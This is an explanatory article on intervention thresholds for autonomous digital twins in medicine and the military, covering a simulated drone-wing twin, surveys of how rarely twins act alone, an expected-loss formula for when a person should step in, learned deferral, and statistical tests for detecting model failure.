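# When a person should step in: intervention thresholds for autonomous digital twins in medicine and the military

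## What is an autonomous digital twin, and where does a person fit in?

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular real thing, such as a patient, an aircraft or a rescue operation. Sensors keep the model up to date, and the model forecasts what the thing will do next, so that decisions about it can be based on its own current condition instead of the average for its kind. An autonomous digital twin also makes decisions that take effect on the real thing without a person approving each one.

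Autonomy is attractive because software can revise a treatment or a flight path many times an hour, all night, for every patient on a ward or every aircraft in a fleet. Few hospitals or air forces have the staff to do that by hand. But models go wrong, sometimes in conditions that nobody foresaw when building them, and then a person has to step in. The intervention threshold is the condition at which that should happen. If it is too cautious, people spend their time approving decisions that were right anyway, and if it is too lax, they step in only after the harm has occurred.

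### Model, shadow and twin

Several recent reviews start from a definition that a committee set out in the US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024). It says that a digital twin mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a natural, engineered or social system. The twin "is dynamically updated with data from its physical twin", can predict, and informs decisions that have some value. The committee added that two-way interaction between the virtual and physical twins is central. It traced the name to planning work at NASA around 2010, where engineers wanted a simulation that would mirror the life of a particular flying vehicle.

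Engineers often sort such systems by the directions in which data flow automatically, a scheme laid out in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026). With a digital model, people move the data by hand both ways. For example, an engineer types in inspection results, runs the model and then changes the machine. With a digital shadow, data flow automatically only from the physical object to the model. With a digital twin, data flow automatically in both directions.

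The two definitions differ on whether a person can be part of the return path. The National Academies allow that path to be "either automatic or with a human- or humans-in-the-loop", so a system that advises a doctor, who then acts, can count as a twin. Under the strict data-flow scheme, the same system is a shadow. Any count of twins therefore depends on the definition used. *Healthcare Digital Twins Across Scales* (Azamfirei, Bica and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a two-way data path does not by itself close the loop. Someone or something must also make a decision, an action must follow, and its consequence must come back as data.

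### Once round the loop

For example, in *A Probabilistic Graphical Model Foundation for Enabling Predictive Digital Twins at Scale*, Kapteyn, Pretorius and Willcox (2020) fitted a structural model to a fixed-wing drone with custom carbon-fibre wings. In the laboratory, they measured the wing, hung loads from its tip, then bent it and let it vibrate. The loading test showed that the wing's skin was 0.73% stiffer than the design values implied, so they corrected the model. They then simulated a mission of successive turns during which the wing suffers damage.

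The loop begins with 24 strain gauges on the upper surface of the wing, which at each time step take noisy measurements of how much the material is stretching.

Next, the software estimates the wing's current damage, which no gauge measures directly. The twin represents damage as two numbers, z1 and z2, which give the percentage of stiffness lost in two regions of the wing. Each can only be 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80, so there are 25 possible conditions. The software gives each condition a probability, based on the previous estimate, the last manoeuvre and how well the condition would explain the new strain readings. The probabilities can be concentrated on one condition or spread across several. In the simulation, the gauges determined z1 well but left z2 rather uncertain.

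The twin forecasts with a second model, which describes how damage tends to grow under each manoeuvre. In the published run, the twin forecasts ten time steps ahead.

The twin then chooses the next turn, either a steep one at 3g, in which the wings carry three times the drone's weight, or a gentler one at 2g. The steep turn shortens the path but strains the wing more. Kapteyn and colleagues scored both sides of this trade-off. A 3g turn scores 0.1 and a 2g turn scores −0.1. A separate health score equals (maximum allowed strain − largest predicted strain) ÷ maximum allowed strain, so it is 1 for an unstrained wing and 0 at the limit. Before the mission, a planning program searched for the rule with the highest weighted sum of expected scores. Under the rule it found, the drone flies 3g turns until z1 reaches 60 and 2g turns after that. The rule does not depend on the second region, because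 damage there hardly affects the wing's strength.

Finally the drone carries out the turn, which loads the wing and changes the strain readings, and the loop starts again. In the simulation, the twin switched to gentler turns within two time steps of when the true damage called for them. The researchers had deliberately made the true damage develop a little differently from the twin's forecast model, so success was not guaranteed. But the only real wing was in the laboratory, and the flight, the damage and the mismatch were all simulated. One successful simulated mission shows that the mechanism can work, but it is little evidence that it is safe in the air.

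### Where a person can stand

Suppose the drone has a remote pilot. With a human in the loop, the pilot sees "2g recommended" on a screen, and the drone turns only after the pilot confirms. With a human on the loop, the drone turns by itself while the pilot watches and can press a button to cancel the manoeuvre.

A person can also be near the loop, which means doing all the work beforehand and being absent during the flight. This was the only human role in the simulation. The researchers chose the scores, their weights, the strain limit and the list of possible damage states, and software did the rest. This is still human control, because whoever decides how much a fast turn is worth also helps decide how damaged the wing must be before the drone slows down. But people exercise that control before the flight, and it covers only the situations they thought of.

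Which position makes sense depends heavily on time. The National Academies' *Feedback Flow from Virtual to Physical* (2024), another chapter of the same report, says "real-time" decisions may allow anywhere from fractions of a second for automated engineering control to minutes or hours for advice to a clinician. The time budget is the interval between the first warning and the last moment when a person can still prevent the harm. If that interval is shorter than a person needs to understand the problem and respond, asking for approval has the same effect as doing nothing, and having a person watch is little better. The chapter also advises designers to decide the person's role early, because the role determines which data the person needs, how often they need it, and how much uncertainty is tolerable. If a twin repeatedly asks for input, its designers must also account for the person's fatigue.

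An intervention threshold is the condition at which a person should approve, stop or replace the twin's action. Someone may set it in advance or judge it on the spot. The drone's switch at 60% stiffness loss swaps one automatic action for another without involving a person, so it is not an intervention threshold. A threshold for the drone might be z1 reaching 80, the top of its scale, beyond which the model cannot represent further damage, or a growing gap between the strains the twin predicts and those the gauges measure. Kapteyn and colleagues compute that gap, averaged over the 24 gauges and scaled by sensor noise, but they use it to score the model, not to call a pilot. *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) gives a medical example, a treatment tool that learns its policy against a patient twin and consults an expert only when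 its uncertainty is high.

Either the person or the system can start a change of control. In an override, the person cancels or replaces the system's action. For example, a pilot might see on camera that a bird has struck the tail, where the twin has no gauges, and cancel the next steep turn. In a hand-back, the system returns control to the person, as when the software detects that its predictions no longer fit the readings and gives the pilot the controls. A hand-back often goes with a fallback mode, the state a system enters when it detects a fault and stops its normal automatic operation. A design can handle overrides well and hand-backs badly, or the reverse, because an override depends on the person having information or judgement that the system lacks, while a hand-back depends on the system detecting its own trouble and the person being ready to take over.

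### How rare full autonomy is

In medicine, almost nobody has built an autonomous twin. *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* (Tudor, Shargo et al., 2025) examined 149 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2017 and mid-2024, that claimed to have created or evaluated a digital twin of a person or part of one. Only 18 of them (12%) met the National Academies' definition of a digital twin.

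| What the "digital twin" turned out to be | Studies |
|---|---|
| Personal model, never used for a treatment decision | 56 |
| Personal model, used once for a decision | 31 |
| Digital twin that makes recommendations to a person | 17 |
| General model of no particular person | 15 |
| Cohort of invented patients | 15 |
| Digital shadow | 14 |
| Digital twin that acts by itself | 1 |

There are fewer than 18 distinct twins, because eight of the studies concerned metabolism and shared three models. One typical twin from the group of 17 simulates how a patient absorbs the painkiller fentanyl through a skin patch. It uses the patient's breathing rate and self-reported pain to stay current, and it recommends when to change the patch. The patient or doctor then decides whether to follow the recommendation.

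The single exception is a proposal that Lai and colleagues published in 2022 for an implantable defibrillator, a device in the chest that stops dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses or shocks. As Tudor and colleagues describe it, the twin learns the patient's normal heart activity, detects an abnormal rhythm, computes a suitable electrical therapy and delivers it. Defibrillators already treat patients without anyone's approval, because a person in the middle of a lethal arrhythmia cannot give it and a doctor would arrive too late. The twin would add continual adjustment of the device's settings to one patient, which clinicians otherwise do. The research group behind the proposal warns on its ShanghaiTech University project page, *Safe and Personalized Implantable Cardiac Devices*, that designers cannot consider every possible state of a human body, so in rare conditions a device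 may work "as designed but not as intended" and injure or kill the patient.

Tudor and colleagues think this rarity is understandable. Few situations justify giving a device unrestricted power to change someone's body, and without an implant there is often no physical way to do it. A model can recommend a diet, for example, but can't carry it out. They also argue that autonomous twins need much stricter validation than advisory ones, because a person who reads the advice adds a layer of safety. That argument is plausible, but it assumes that the person will catch the errors. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to believe an automated system's output without checking it, and a person who accepts every recommendation adds little safety. The field is also far from strict validation. Only two of the 149 studies even mentioned the full procedure that the National Academies call for,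 which covers checking the code, checking the model against reality and quantifying the uncertainty, though about two thirds did part of it.

Newer evidence is consistent with this. Azamfirei and colleagues searched the literature from 2022 to July 2026 and reviewed 44 publications, none of which described a twin acting on its counterpart without a human decision in between. They did not claim that their narrative review was exhaustive, only one author did the screening, and most of the 44 publications were themselves reviews. They also did not look for unpublished reports from manufacturers, so they could have missed a commercial system. The situation outside medicine is only somewhat different. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier review in which fewer than 10% of digital-twin studies demonstrated any feedback from the model to the physical system.

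### What defence twins do now

Armed forces use digital twins mostly to maintain equipment, train people and plan. Giberna, Voos and colleagues surveyed the field in *On Digital Twins in Defence* and gathered 32 questionnaire responses from industry and European defence ministries. Their examples include structural twins for the F-35 fighter, which combine information on an aircraft's materials, tests and configuration. The F110 frigate's twin processes data from equipment and crew, and lets sailors practise manoeuvres. The shipbuilder Fincantieri offers a twin for its FCX30 warship to predict maintenance needs, help save energy and support decisions during operation. The survey also includes a system for the port of Bremen, which the reviewers describe as closer to a digital shadow.

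Nobody seems to have counted how many military twins act, as Tudor and colleagues did for health, and secrecy would make such a count hard to trust. The survey describes automatic adjustment through motors and valves as something a twin of a vehicle or machine can support. Among the ships, the closest example is the architecture of Navantia, the F110's builder, whose interface is meant to support higher-level decisions and also execute them. This describes the design, and there is no record of how often the interface executes anything without a sailor's consent. Twins of soldiers are even further off. *Digital twin modelling for combat and operational environments* (Siddiqui and Khan, 2025) offers a roadmap for models that would forecast exhaustion, injury or medical emergencies and advise on missions. In the United States, the Automotive Research Center's *Enhancing Military Digital Twins*,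 a project with an Army partner that began in 2025, aims to achieve "autonomous monitoring and control" in combat search and rescue, and also to help commanders make better-informed decisions. The autonomous control is still only a goal.

### Three kinds of evidence

If autonomous twins are this scarce, most evidence on when to interrupt them has to come from elsewhere. True digital twins, such as the drone, show how a model can estimate its own uncertainty and where a threshold could go. They provide little evidence of how people behave when the threshold is crossed, because so few have ever been used with both a person in the loop and a real machine or patient.

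Closed-loop devices built on some model of the patient or machine fill part of that gap. A closed-loop medical device measures a bodily variable and adjusts treatment to control it, as automated insulin delivery does with blood sugar and some experimental systems do with the blood pressure of wounded soldiers. Tudor and colleagues included only studies that used the term "digital twin", so their table can omit a device that acts by itself every few minutes. Defibrillators again show how blurred the boundary is. Standard pacing, a painless alternative to a shock, stops roughly half of rapid ventricular arrhythmias, according to *Real World Performance of an Individualized Antitachycardia Pacing Algorithm* (2025). The individualized algorithm chooses the number and timing of the pulses in real time to suit the patient's current condition and the particular arrhythmia. Whether it contains a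 model of the patient or only a good rule for reacting to one is a matter of degree. Because devices like this have a record of use with real patients, they are the best available guide to handing over control in medicine, although many forecast only a short way ahead and control a single variable.

The remaining evidence comes from automation without a digital twin, such as air-defence systems and aircraft autopilots. A person supervising one of these systems has limited time to decide whether a machine that is usually right is wrong this time. The supervisor of an autonomous twin would face the same problem, so findings about attention, trust and reaction time have a fair chance of carrying over. Error rates do not carry over, because how often a radar misclassifies an aircraft has no bearing on how often a model of a heart is wrong.

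## How can the point for stepping in be calculated?

An intervention threshold can be calculated by comparing the expected loss if the twin carries on alone with the expected loss if a person steps in. An expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. The arithmetic is short and applies to both drug pumps and drones, but finding trustworthy numbers for it is much harder.

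### The formula

The calculation uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that the twin's action is wrong.
- L is the loss from a wrong action, in whatever unit suits the case, such as deaths, money or days in hospital.
- m is the share of the twin's errors that the person fails to correct.
- s is the share of the twin's right actions that the person spoils.
- c is the cost of interrupting, including the person's time and any harm from the delay.

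If nobody steps in, the expected loss is pL. If a person does, things can still go wrong in two ways. Either the twin was wrong and the person fails to correct it, which has probability pm, or the twin was right and the person spoils its action, which has probability (1 − p)s. The expected loss is then [pm + (1 − p)s]L + c. Stepping in is the better choice when

pL > [pm + (1 − p)s]L + c.

Dividing by L and collecting the terms in p gives

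p > (s + c/L) / (1 − m + s).

The right-hand side is the intervention threshold. Suppose the drone from the previous section has a careful remote pilot who misses 20% of the twin's errors (m = 0.2) and spoils 2% of its right actions (s = 0.02). An interruption does 1% as much harm as a wrong action (c/L = 0.01). The threshold is then 0.03 ÷ 0.82, or about 3.7%. If the twin is about to fly a steep turn and there is a 5% chance that the wing is too damaged for it, the pilot should step in. If the pilot is instead hurried, missing 50% of the errors (m = 0.5) and spoiling 10% of the right actions (s = 0.1), the threshold rises to 0.11 ÷ 0.60, or about 18%, and a 5% chance of damage no longer justifies calling the pilot.

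As the stakes L grow, c/L shrinks towards zero and the threshold falls towards s/(1 − m + s), but never below it. This limit is 2.4% for the careful pilot and 17% for the hurried one. It exists because a pilot who takes over can also crash the drone, and a more valuable drone makes that mistake worse too. When c/L is greater than 1 − m, the threshold is above 100%, so calling a person is never worthwhile. Implantable defibrillators, which cannot wait for a doctor, are in roughly this position.

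The probability p is the chance that the *action* is wrong. A twin's estimates of the world can be very uncertain even when its action is almost certainly right. For example, the drone twin's estimates were uncertain mainly about damage that hardly affected which turn was best, so a pilot who responded to every uncertain estimate would have stepped in unnecessarily.

### A thousand decisions

The formula deals with one decision at a time. The following example shows what it implies for a whole shift by comparing four policies for a twin that makes 1,000 decisions, 10 of them wrong. A sensitive trigger flags 9 of the wrong decisions and 50 of the right ones, while a strict trigger flags 6 wrong and 10 right. These numbers and the values of m and s are invented.

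| Policy | Reviews | Errors left, careful reviewer | Errors left, hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 21.8 | 104 |
| Sensitive trigger | 59 | 3.8 | 10.5 |
| Strict trigger | 16 | 5.4 | 8.0 |

Reviewing every decision more than doubles the errors, even with the careful reviewer. That reviewer corrects 8 of the 10 wrong decisions but wrongly changes 2% of the 990 right ones, which adds 19.8 new errors to the 2 that remain. The average decision has a 1% chance of being wrong, well below the 3.7% at which this person's review becomes worthwhile.

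With the sensitive trigger, 3.8 errors remain: 1 that it failed to flag, 1.8 that the careful reviewer missed and 1 that the reviewer caused. With the strict trigger, 5.4 remain: 4, 1.2 and 0.2 respectively. The sensitive trigger therefore prevents 1.6 more errors but requires 43 more reviews, or about 27 per additional error prevented. It is the better choice if an interruption does a hundredth as much harm as an error, as assumed above, but not if it does a twentieth as much.

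With the hurried reviewer, the ranking changes and the sensitive trigger is slightly worse than no review at all. This is because three of the 43 extra cases (7%) are wrong, which is above the careful reviewer's threshold but below the hurried reviewer's. An engineer therefore can't choose the best sensitivity for an alarm without knowing who will answer it and what state they will be in.

### Doctors, character readers and alarms

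Doctors needed this mathematics before digital twins existed, to decide whether to treat a patient who might not have the disease. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who is not. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat at any probability above 10%.

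Pauker and Kassirer then added an imperfect test in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), and the single treatment threshold split in two. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile only in between, where the result can change the decision. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the lower threshold as

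[(1 − Sp)l + t] / [(1 − Sp)l + Se·b].

Here Se is the share of ill people whom the test detects, Sp is the share of healthy people whom it clears, b is the benefit of treating the ill, l is the loss from treating the healthy, and t is the cost and harm of the test. The original paper uses a different symbol for t. If the "disease" is an error by the twin and the "test" is a person's review, then Se is 1 − m, Sp is 1 − s, and t is c. When b and l both equal L, the expression becomes the intervention threshold above.

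The medical version is more flexible because b and l can differ. A pilot who needlessly replaces a steep turn with a gentle one loses a little time, but missing a crack may mean losing the aircraft. If spoiling a right action does only a tenth as much harm as leaving a wrong one uncorrected, the careful pilot's threshold falls from 3.7% to 1.5%.

The calculation also gives an upper threshold, which discussions of human oversight tend to leave out. If an action is more likely than this to be wrong, the system should drop it without waiting for anyone, for instance by entering a fallback mode. The upper threshold is about 82% for the careful reviewer and 64% for the hurried one, so the range in which the hurried reviewer is worth asking is narrower at both ends. The calculation assumes that dropping the action corrects the error. This is true when there are only two options, such as giving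 a shock or withholding it, but often false when there are many.

Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have made little use of the threshold model because its answers have seemed implausibly far from the thresholds on which they act. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) reviewed five studies in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* and found a very wide gap for tuberculosis. In one study, 28 health professionals in Rwanda put the treatment threshold at 52.5% by intuition, while a calculation from published risks gave 2.7%. In another, 242 professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh gave a typical answer of 25%, compared with a calculated threshold of 5.9%.

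One explanation is that doctors regret a death caused by needless treatment more than a death from untreated disease. Including cost and regret in the Rwandan study's calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, which closes only part of the gap. De Rooij and colleagues point out that such calculations can overlook real pressures, such as overstretched clinics, so the doctors are not necessarily wrong. Similarly, a person supervising a twin may well hesitate to override it because they fear causing harm themselves more than letting the twin cause it.

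The engineer C. K. Chow reached a simpler rule while studying when a machine that reads characters should refuse to name one. This reject rule, set out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gives the best tradeoff between errors and refusals. In the version with a fixed penalty for rejection, according to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the machine should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds that penalty. This is the intervention threshold for a perfect reviewer, for whom m and s are both zero and the formula reduces to p > c/L, or 1% in the example. Anyone who applied this rule to the careful pilot would call for help at probabilities between 1% and 3.7%, where the pilot does more harm than good on average.

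Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman brought human error into the comparison in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000), which examines whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their method needs each candidate's chances of a miss and of a false alarm, the benefit of right decisions and the harm of wrong ones, and the prior chance of a failure. A twin that never checks its own actions counts as a detector that misses all of its own errors and raises no false alarms. Comparing it with a person who misses a share m of the errors and raises false alarms at a rate s, and adding a penalty c for involving the person, gives the intervention threshold again.

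### Training a model to ask

Single values of m and s leave out differences between cases. A radiologist may be excellent at spotting fractures but mediocre at judging heart size, so the threshold would ideally vary by case. Learned deferral attempts this by training a model to hand over the cases that a person handles better.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the best possible rule, drawn from earlier work, which is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on this case. This is the comparison that produced the formula, with c set to zero, because pm + (1 − p)s is the person's chance of ending up wrong. The rule improves on the formula by letting both chances depend on the case.

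Mozannar and Sontag introduced a common training method in 2020. The model has one output for each possible answer and an extra output for "pass this on". Each training example includes the true answer and an expert's answer. Training raises the score of the true answer, and also raises the score of the extra output if the expert was right. Once trained, the model passes a case to an expert when the extra output has the highest score.

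Researchers have usually tested such systems on simulated experts. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read for 14 findings, both with and without help from an AI. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, and the radiologists alone 91.9%. Ordinary learned deferral also reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. The researchers then gave the model a third option, passing the case on together with the AI's opinion. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a person.

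The model reached 97.5% even when its only input was which finding was in question, so the result is weaker support for showing people the machine's opinion selectively than it first appears. On these data, a fixed list of who is best at each finding might be enough, and doctors can read a list and argue with it. The dataset was also small, and Sun and colleagues had to pool up to ten radiologists into one composite reader, so the result does not describe any actual person. Ordinary deferral did beat both the AI and the human readers on two larger sets of X-rays. The human readings in those sets were real, but the researchers simulated the AI's performance and that of people using its help.

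*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews CoDoC, a deferral system for medical images. In breast cancer and tuberculosis cases, CoDoC produced fewer false alarms and required fewer human readings than workflows in which people read every image.

More recently, Mou and colleagues allowed for the expert's performance changing during the day. Their model uses the expert's recent record and defers less as the expert tires. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, whose accuracy fell during each day and recovered less towards the end of the week. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.836, up from 0.792 with ordinary deferral. They had exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so a hospital should not expect so large a gain. They also replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled everyday pictures,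 and accuracy improved by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points. The last gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Mou and colleagues' model gets data on the expert's accuracy only from the cases it defers, so once it has stopped deferring to a tired expert, it can't detect that the expert has recovered. The researchers suggest occasionally deferring a case to check.

Asking a person to review cases can itself cause fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates this by adding one unit to the reviewer's workload with every referral. The reviewer's accuracy first rises with practice and then falls, in one example from 90% to a peak of 100% and then towards 70%. The calculation therefore has to include the effect of each interruption on later reviews, and the right threshold changes over the day. Zhang and colleagues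 trained their system to account for this, with upper and lower limits on how many cases the person receives. It outperformed older methods across the range of human involvement they tested, but the simulated reviewers followed the same type of fatigue curve in training and testing, and never recovered within a session.

All of these experiments concern separate images or short texts, but a twin makes decisions in sequence, and one wrong dose changes the condition of the patient who receives the next. Some researchers have extended deferral to such sequences, but working digital twins mostly rely on simpler methods. In a typical arrangement, described in *Cyber-Physical Digital Factory Architecture as the Enabler of Disembodied Work* (2026), machines run by themselves while they meet preset criteria for confidence and safety, and a remote operator takes over when they don't. Chen and colleagues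 found that the conditions for acting or calling a person are generally fixed in advance, and they list adaptive conditions among the open problems.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The estimate p is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 4% of the actions to which the twin assigns a 4% chance of error are wrong. Suppose a twin assigns a 3% chance of error to actions that are wrong 6% of the time. The careful reviewer, whose threshold is 3.7%, never sees these actions, although each review would have saved about 2% of L on average.

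Twins do not automatically produce calibrated probabilities. Chen and colleagues explain that many common methods measure the model's confidence in its prediction, given its training data, rather than how widely the real outcome may vary. The results also depend on technical choices such as the model's architecture. Engineers can correct the estimates using observed errors, but this requires plenty of data, and errors are rare. If a twin made 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. When the probabilities are inaccurate, the best rule for using them is no longer optimal. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* demonstrates this for Chow's rule and proposes a separate threshold for each category, which improved results on remote-sensing images. A twin could similarly have one threshold for raising a dose and another for lowering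 it.

Even a calibrated p can give the wrong threshold if p and L refer to different events. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss a similar problem in treatment to prevent another blood clot. The new clot is both the disease and the bad outcome, so the standard model counts the same harm twice. For a twin, "wrong" might mean that the dose differed from what an expert would have given, in which case L has to be the average loss over all wrong doses, including the many that do no harm. It might instead mean that the patient came to harm, in which case L has to be the loss from that harm. If a designer combines the probability of harm with the average loss per wrong dose, the calculation discounts for harmless errors twice and makes stepping in look less worthwhile than it is.

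The formula also uses the same m for every error, but the cases a twin gets wrong are often hard for people too. A failing sensor misleads both the software and the nurse who reads its display. Suppose the careful reviewer, who catches 80% of errors in general, catches only 30% of those the twin flags. The threshold then rises from 3.7% to 9.4%, and the sensitive trigger leaves 8.3 errors in 1,000 instead of 3.8. Böttcher and Felder's method for combining several medical tests likewise assumes that the tests err independently, and they acknowledge that this may not hold in practice. *Systems with Human Monitors* analyses an automatic alarm and a human operator that monitor partly overlapping, noisy information. Designers usually set such an alarm to the level at which it performs best alone, but the analysis showed that this is not the best level for the alarm and operator together. Anyone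 measuring m should therefore use the cases the trigger would send to the reviewer, not a representative sample of all cases.

Finally, a reviewer has to be available. If a ward has time for 20 reviews, the sensitive trigger leaves 39 cases in a queue, and those patients may be harmed while they wait. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies language models that refer questions to a limited pool of experts, lets the penalty for deferring vary with how busy the experts are. In the formula, this penalty is c, which rises as the queue grows and raises the threshold. This is sensible for any single case, but it makes a patient's chance of human attention depend on how many other patients are in trouble. A hospital that finds this unacceptable has to hire more reviewers.

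### Decisions that expected loss should perhaps not settle

Some people reject the calculation for certain decisions. They hold that a human should decide whether to kill someone or end a patient's treatment, however few errors a machine would make. They argue that the person whose life is at stake deserves a decision from someone who can grasp what a death means, and that somebody must be answerable for that decision. Even Sheridan and Parasuraman, whose method rests on expected value, discussed other criteria for choosing between people and machines.

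The formula can account for part of this objection. Let V be the loss from acting without a person, in addition to any loss from error. The expected loss from leaving the twin alone is then pL + V, and the threshold becomes (s + c/L − V/L)/(1 − m + s). For the careful reviewer, the threshold reaches zero when V is 3% of L. So anyone who thinks that letting a machine decide to kill someone is at least a thirtieth as bad as killing someone by mistake should want that reviewer to check every such decision.

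The stricter form of the objection does not fit the calculation, because it requires a human decision no matter how many errors could be avoided without one. In the invented example, reviewing all 1,000 decisions leaves 21.8 errors, while the sensitive trigger leaves 3.8, and the people harmed by the 18 additional errors have a complaint too. Defenders of the rule can answer that the number of errors depends on the reviewer. If the careful reviewer turned fewer than about 0.8% of right actions into wrong ones, reviewing everything would leave fewer errors than reviewing nothing, so defenders can consistently demand better training and more time for each decision. But a reviewer who approves whatever appears on the screen should satisfy neither side, since the machine is then still making the decision.

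## Which signals show that a twin should no longer act alone?

The intervention threshold is a value of p, the chance that the twin's action is wrong. No instrument measures p, so software has to infer it from signs of trouble, such as a missed forecast, an implausible reading or a pump running at its limit. The statistical tests for these signs work for any twin, but the evidence about failures comes mostly from medicine, including neural twins that researchers tested on recorded patient data, and sensors and automatic controllers that patients already use.

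### A forecast that missed

The most basic check compares each measurement with the twin's prediction. A gap of 30 units may be routine for one patient and alarming for another, so the residual test scales it:

d² = (measured value − predicted value)² ÷ expected variance of the gap.

Suppose a twin predicts a blood glucose of 120 mg/dL. The forecast has a standard deviation of 12 and the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 9. If the two errors are independent, their variances add up to 144 + 81 = 225, so the combined standard deviation is 15. If the sensor then reads 150, the gap is 30 and d² = 30² ÷ 225 = 4.0.

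If the model is right and its errors follow a bell curve, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and only 5% of its values exceed 3.84. A result of 4.0 is just over this limit, so the software flags it.

With several sensors, the formula becomes νᵀS⁻¹ν, where ν is the list of gaps and S is the matrix of their expected variances and covariances. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) explains that the degrees of freedom then equal the number of measurements. For the drone's 24 strain gauges, the 5% limit would be 36.4. The test can run during operation because it needs only the readings, not the true state of the wing or patient.

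A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day. At a 5% false-flag rate, a twin that is working correctly would raise about 14 false flags a day. Requiring two flags in a row cuts this to 288 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.7, if the errors are independent.

Successive errors are often not independent. If a patient eats a snack without logging it, the forecasts may be too low for an hour. Lying on the sensor in bed can distort several readings in a row. And if a twin forecasts half an hour ahead every five minutes, consecutive forecasts overlap, so one unexpected event can cause errors in several of them. If a reading that exceeds the limit has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the two-in-a-row rule produces about seven alarms a day instead of 0.7.

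A flag also has to be converted into p, the probability that the action is wrong. Suppose 1% of the twin's actions are wrong, and the test flags half of the wrong actions and 5% of the right ones. Of 1,000 actions, it flags 5 wrong ones and about 50 right ones, so a flagged action has a 9% chance of being wrong. That is above the 3.7% threshold for calling the careful reviewer from the previous section, but below the 18% threshold for calling the hurried one.

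### Small errors that persist

The residual test is poor at finding small, steady errors. If the glucose forecasts become 10 mg/dL too low, the share of readings over the limit rises only from 5% to about 10%.

One remedy is to average d² over a window of readings. *Real-time Estimator of Actuator Control and Health (REACH)* (2026), a paper on a soft robot modelled on an eel, compares this average with an upper and a lower limit. For an hour of glucose readings, the average for a twin that is working properly would lie between 0.37 and 1.94 about 95% of the time. A higher value suggests that the twin's forecasts are biased, and a lower one that it overstates its uncertainty.

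The average d² is misleading if the software has already discarded the readings that looked wrong, according to *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025). For example, if it discards every reading with d² above 3.84, a healthy twin averages 0.76 instead of 1. A twin whose errors are 20% larger than it assumes averages 0.89, so it looks too cautious when it is overconfident.

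A cumulative-sum test is better at detecting steady errors. The software subtracts a small allowance from each gap, adds the result to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. With an allowance of 5 mg/dL and an alarm limit of 120, random errors mostly cancel out, but a constant error of 10 adds an average of 5 to the total at each reading, so the alarm sounds after about two hours. A twin that is working properly would still set it off about once a week. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects forecasts that are too high.

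Correlated errors cause more false alarms in this test too. But the effect of a snack fades within hours, while a failing model stays wrong, so engineers can replay months of normal records and choose a limit that most snacks do not reach. This limit delays detection. Chen and colleagues point out that forecasts may also become worse only some time after conditions have changed, which adds to the delay. Some drift tests therefore compare incoming data with older data. These tests can react earlier, but a change in the data does not prove that the model is wrong. For example, a patient on holiday may eat differently but respond to insulin exactly as before.

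Slow drift is hardest to detect in a twin that keeps adjusting itself to new data. Vallée (2026), in *Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support*, calls this "instrument drift", in which small biases in the updating accumulate and the twin stays coherent while it diverges from the patient. Suppose an infection makes a patient less sensitive to insulin, but the twin attributes each rise in glucose to an unlogged meal. Its forecasts still match the readings, but its estimate of insulin sensitivity, on which the next dose depends, is wrong. Checking the twin's estimates could reveal the error, because the twin would be inferring meals that the patient did not eat.

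### Uncertain forecasts and unfamiliar conditions

The residual test can be run only once the actual value is known, but a forecast interval can give a warning beforehand. If a twin forecasts blood sugar of 110 mg/dL plus or minus 25, the whole range is above 70, the usual limit for low blood sugar. If the interval widens to plus or minus 50, it extends down to 60, and a dose of insulin that seemed safe may not be. A sensible trigger is therefore an interval of any width that includes a value at which a different action would be better.

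Conformal prediction sets the width of the forecast interval from the twin's past errors, without assuming that they follow a bell curve. An engineer takes, say, 99 past forecasts not used in training and sorts their errors by size. If the 95th smallest is 38 mg/dL, the new interval is the forecast plus or minus 38. It contains the true value at least 95% of the time, as long as the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. To make the interval wider when the model is less certain, the engineer can divide each past error by the model's uncertainty estimate for that forecast before sorting, then multiply the 95th smallest result by the current estimate.

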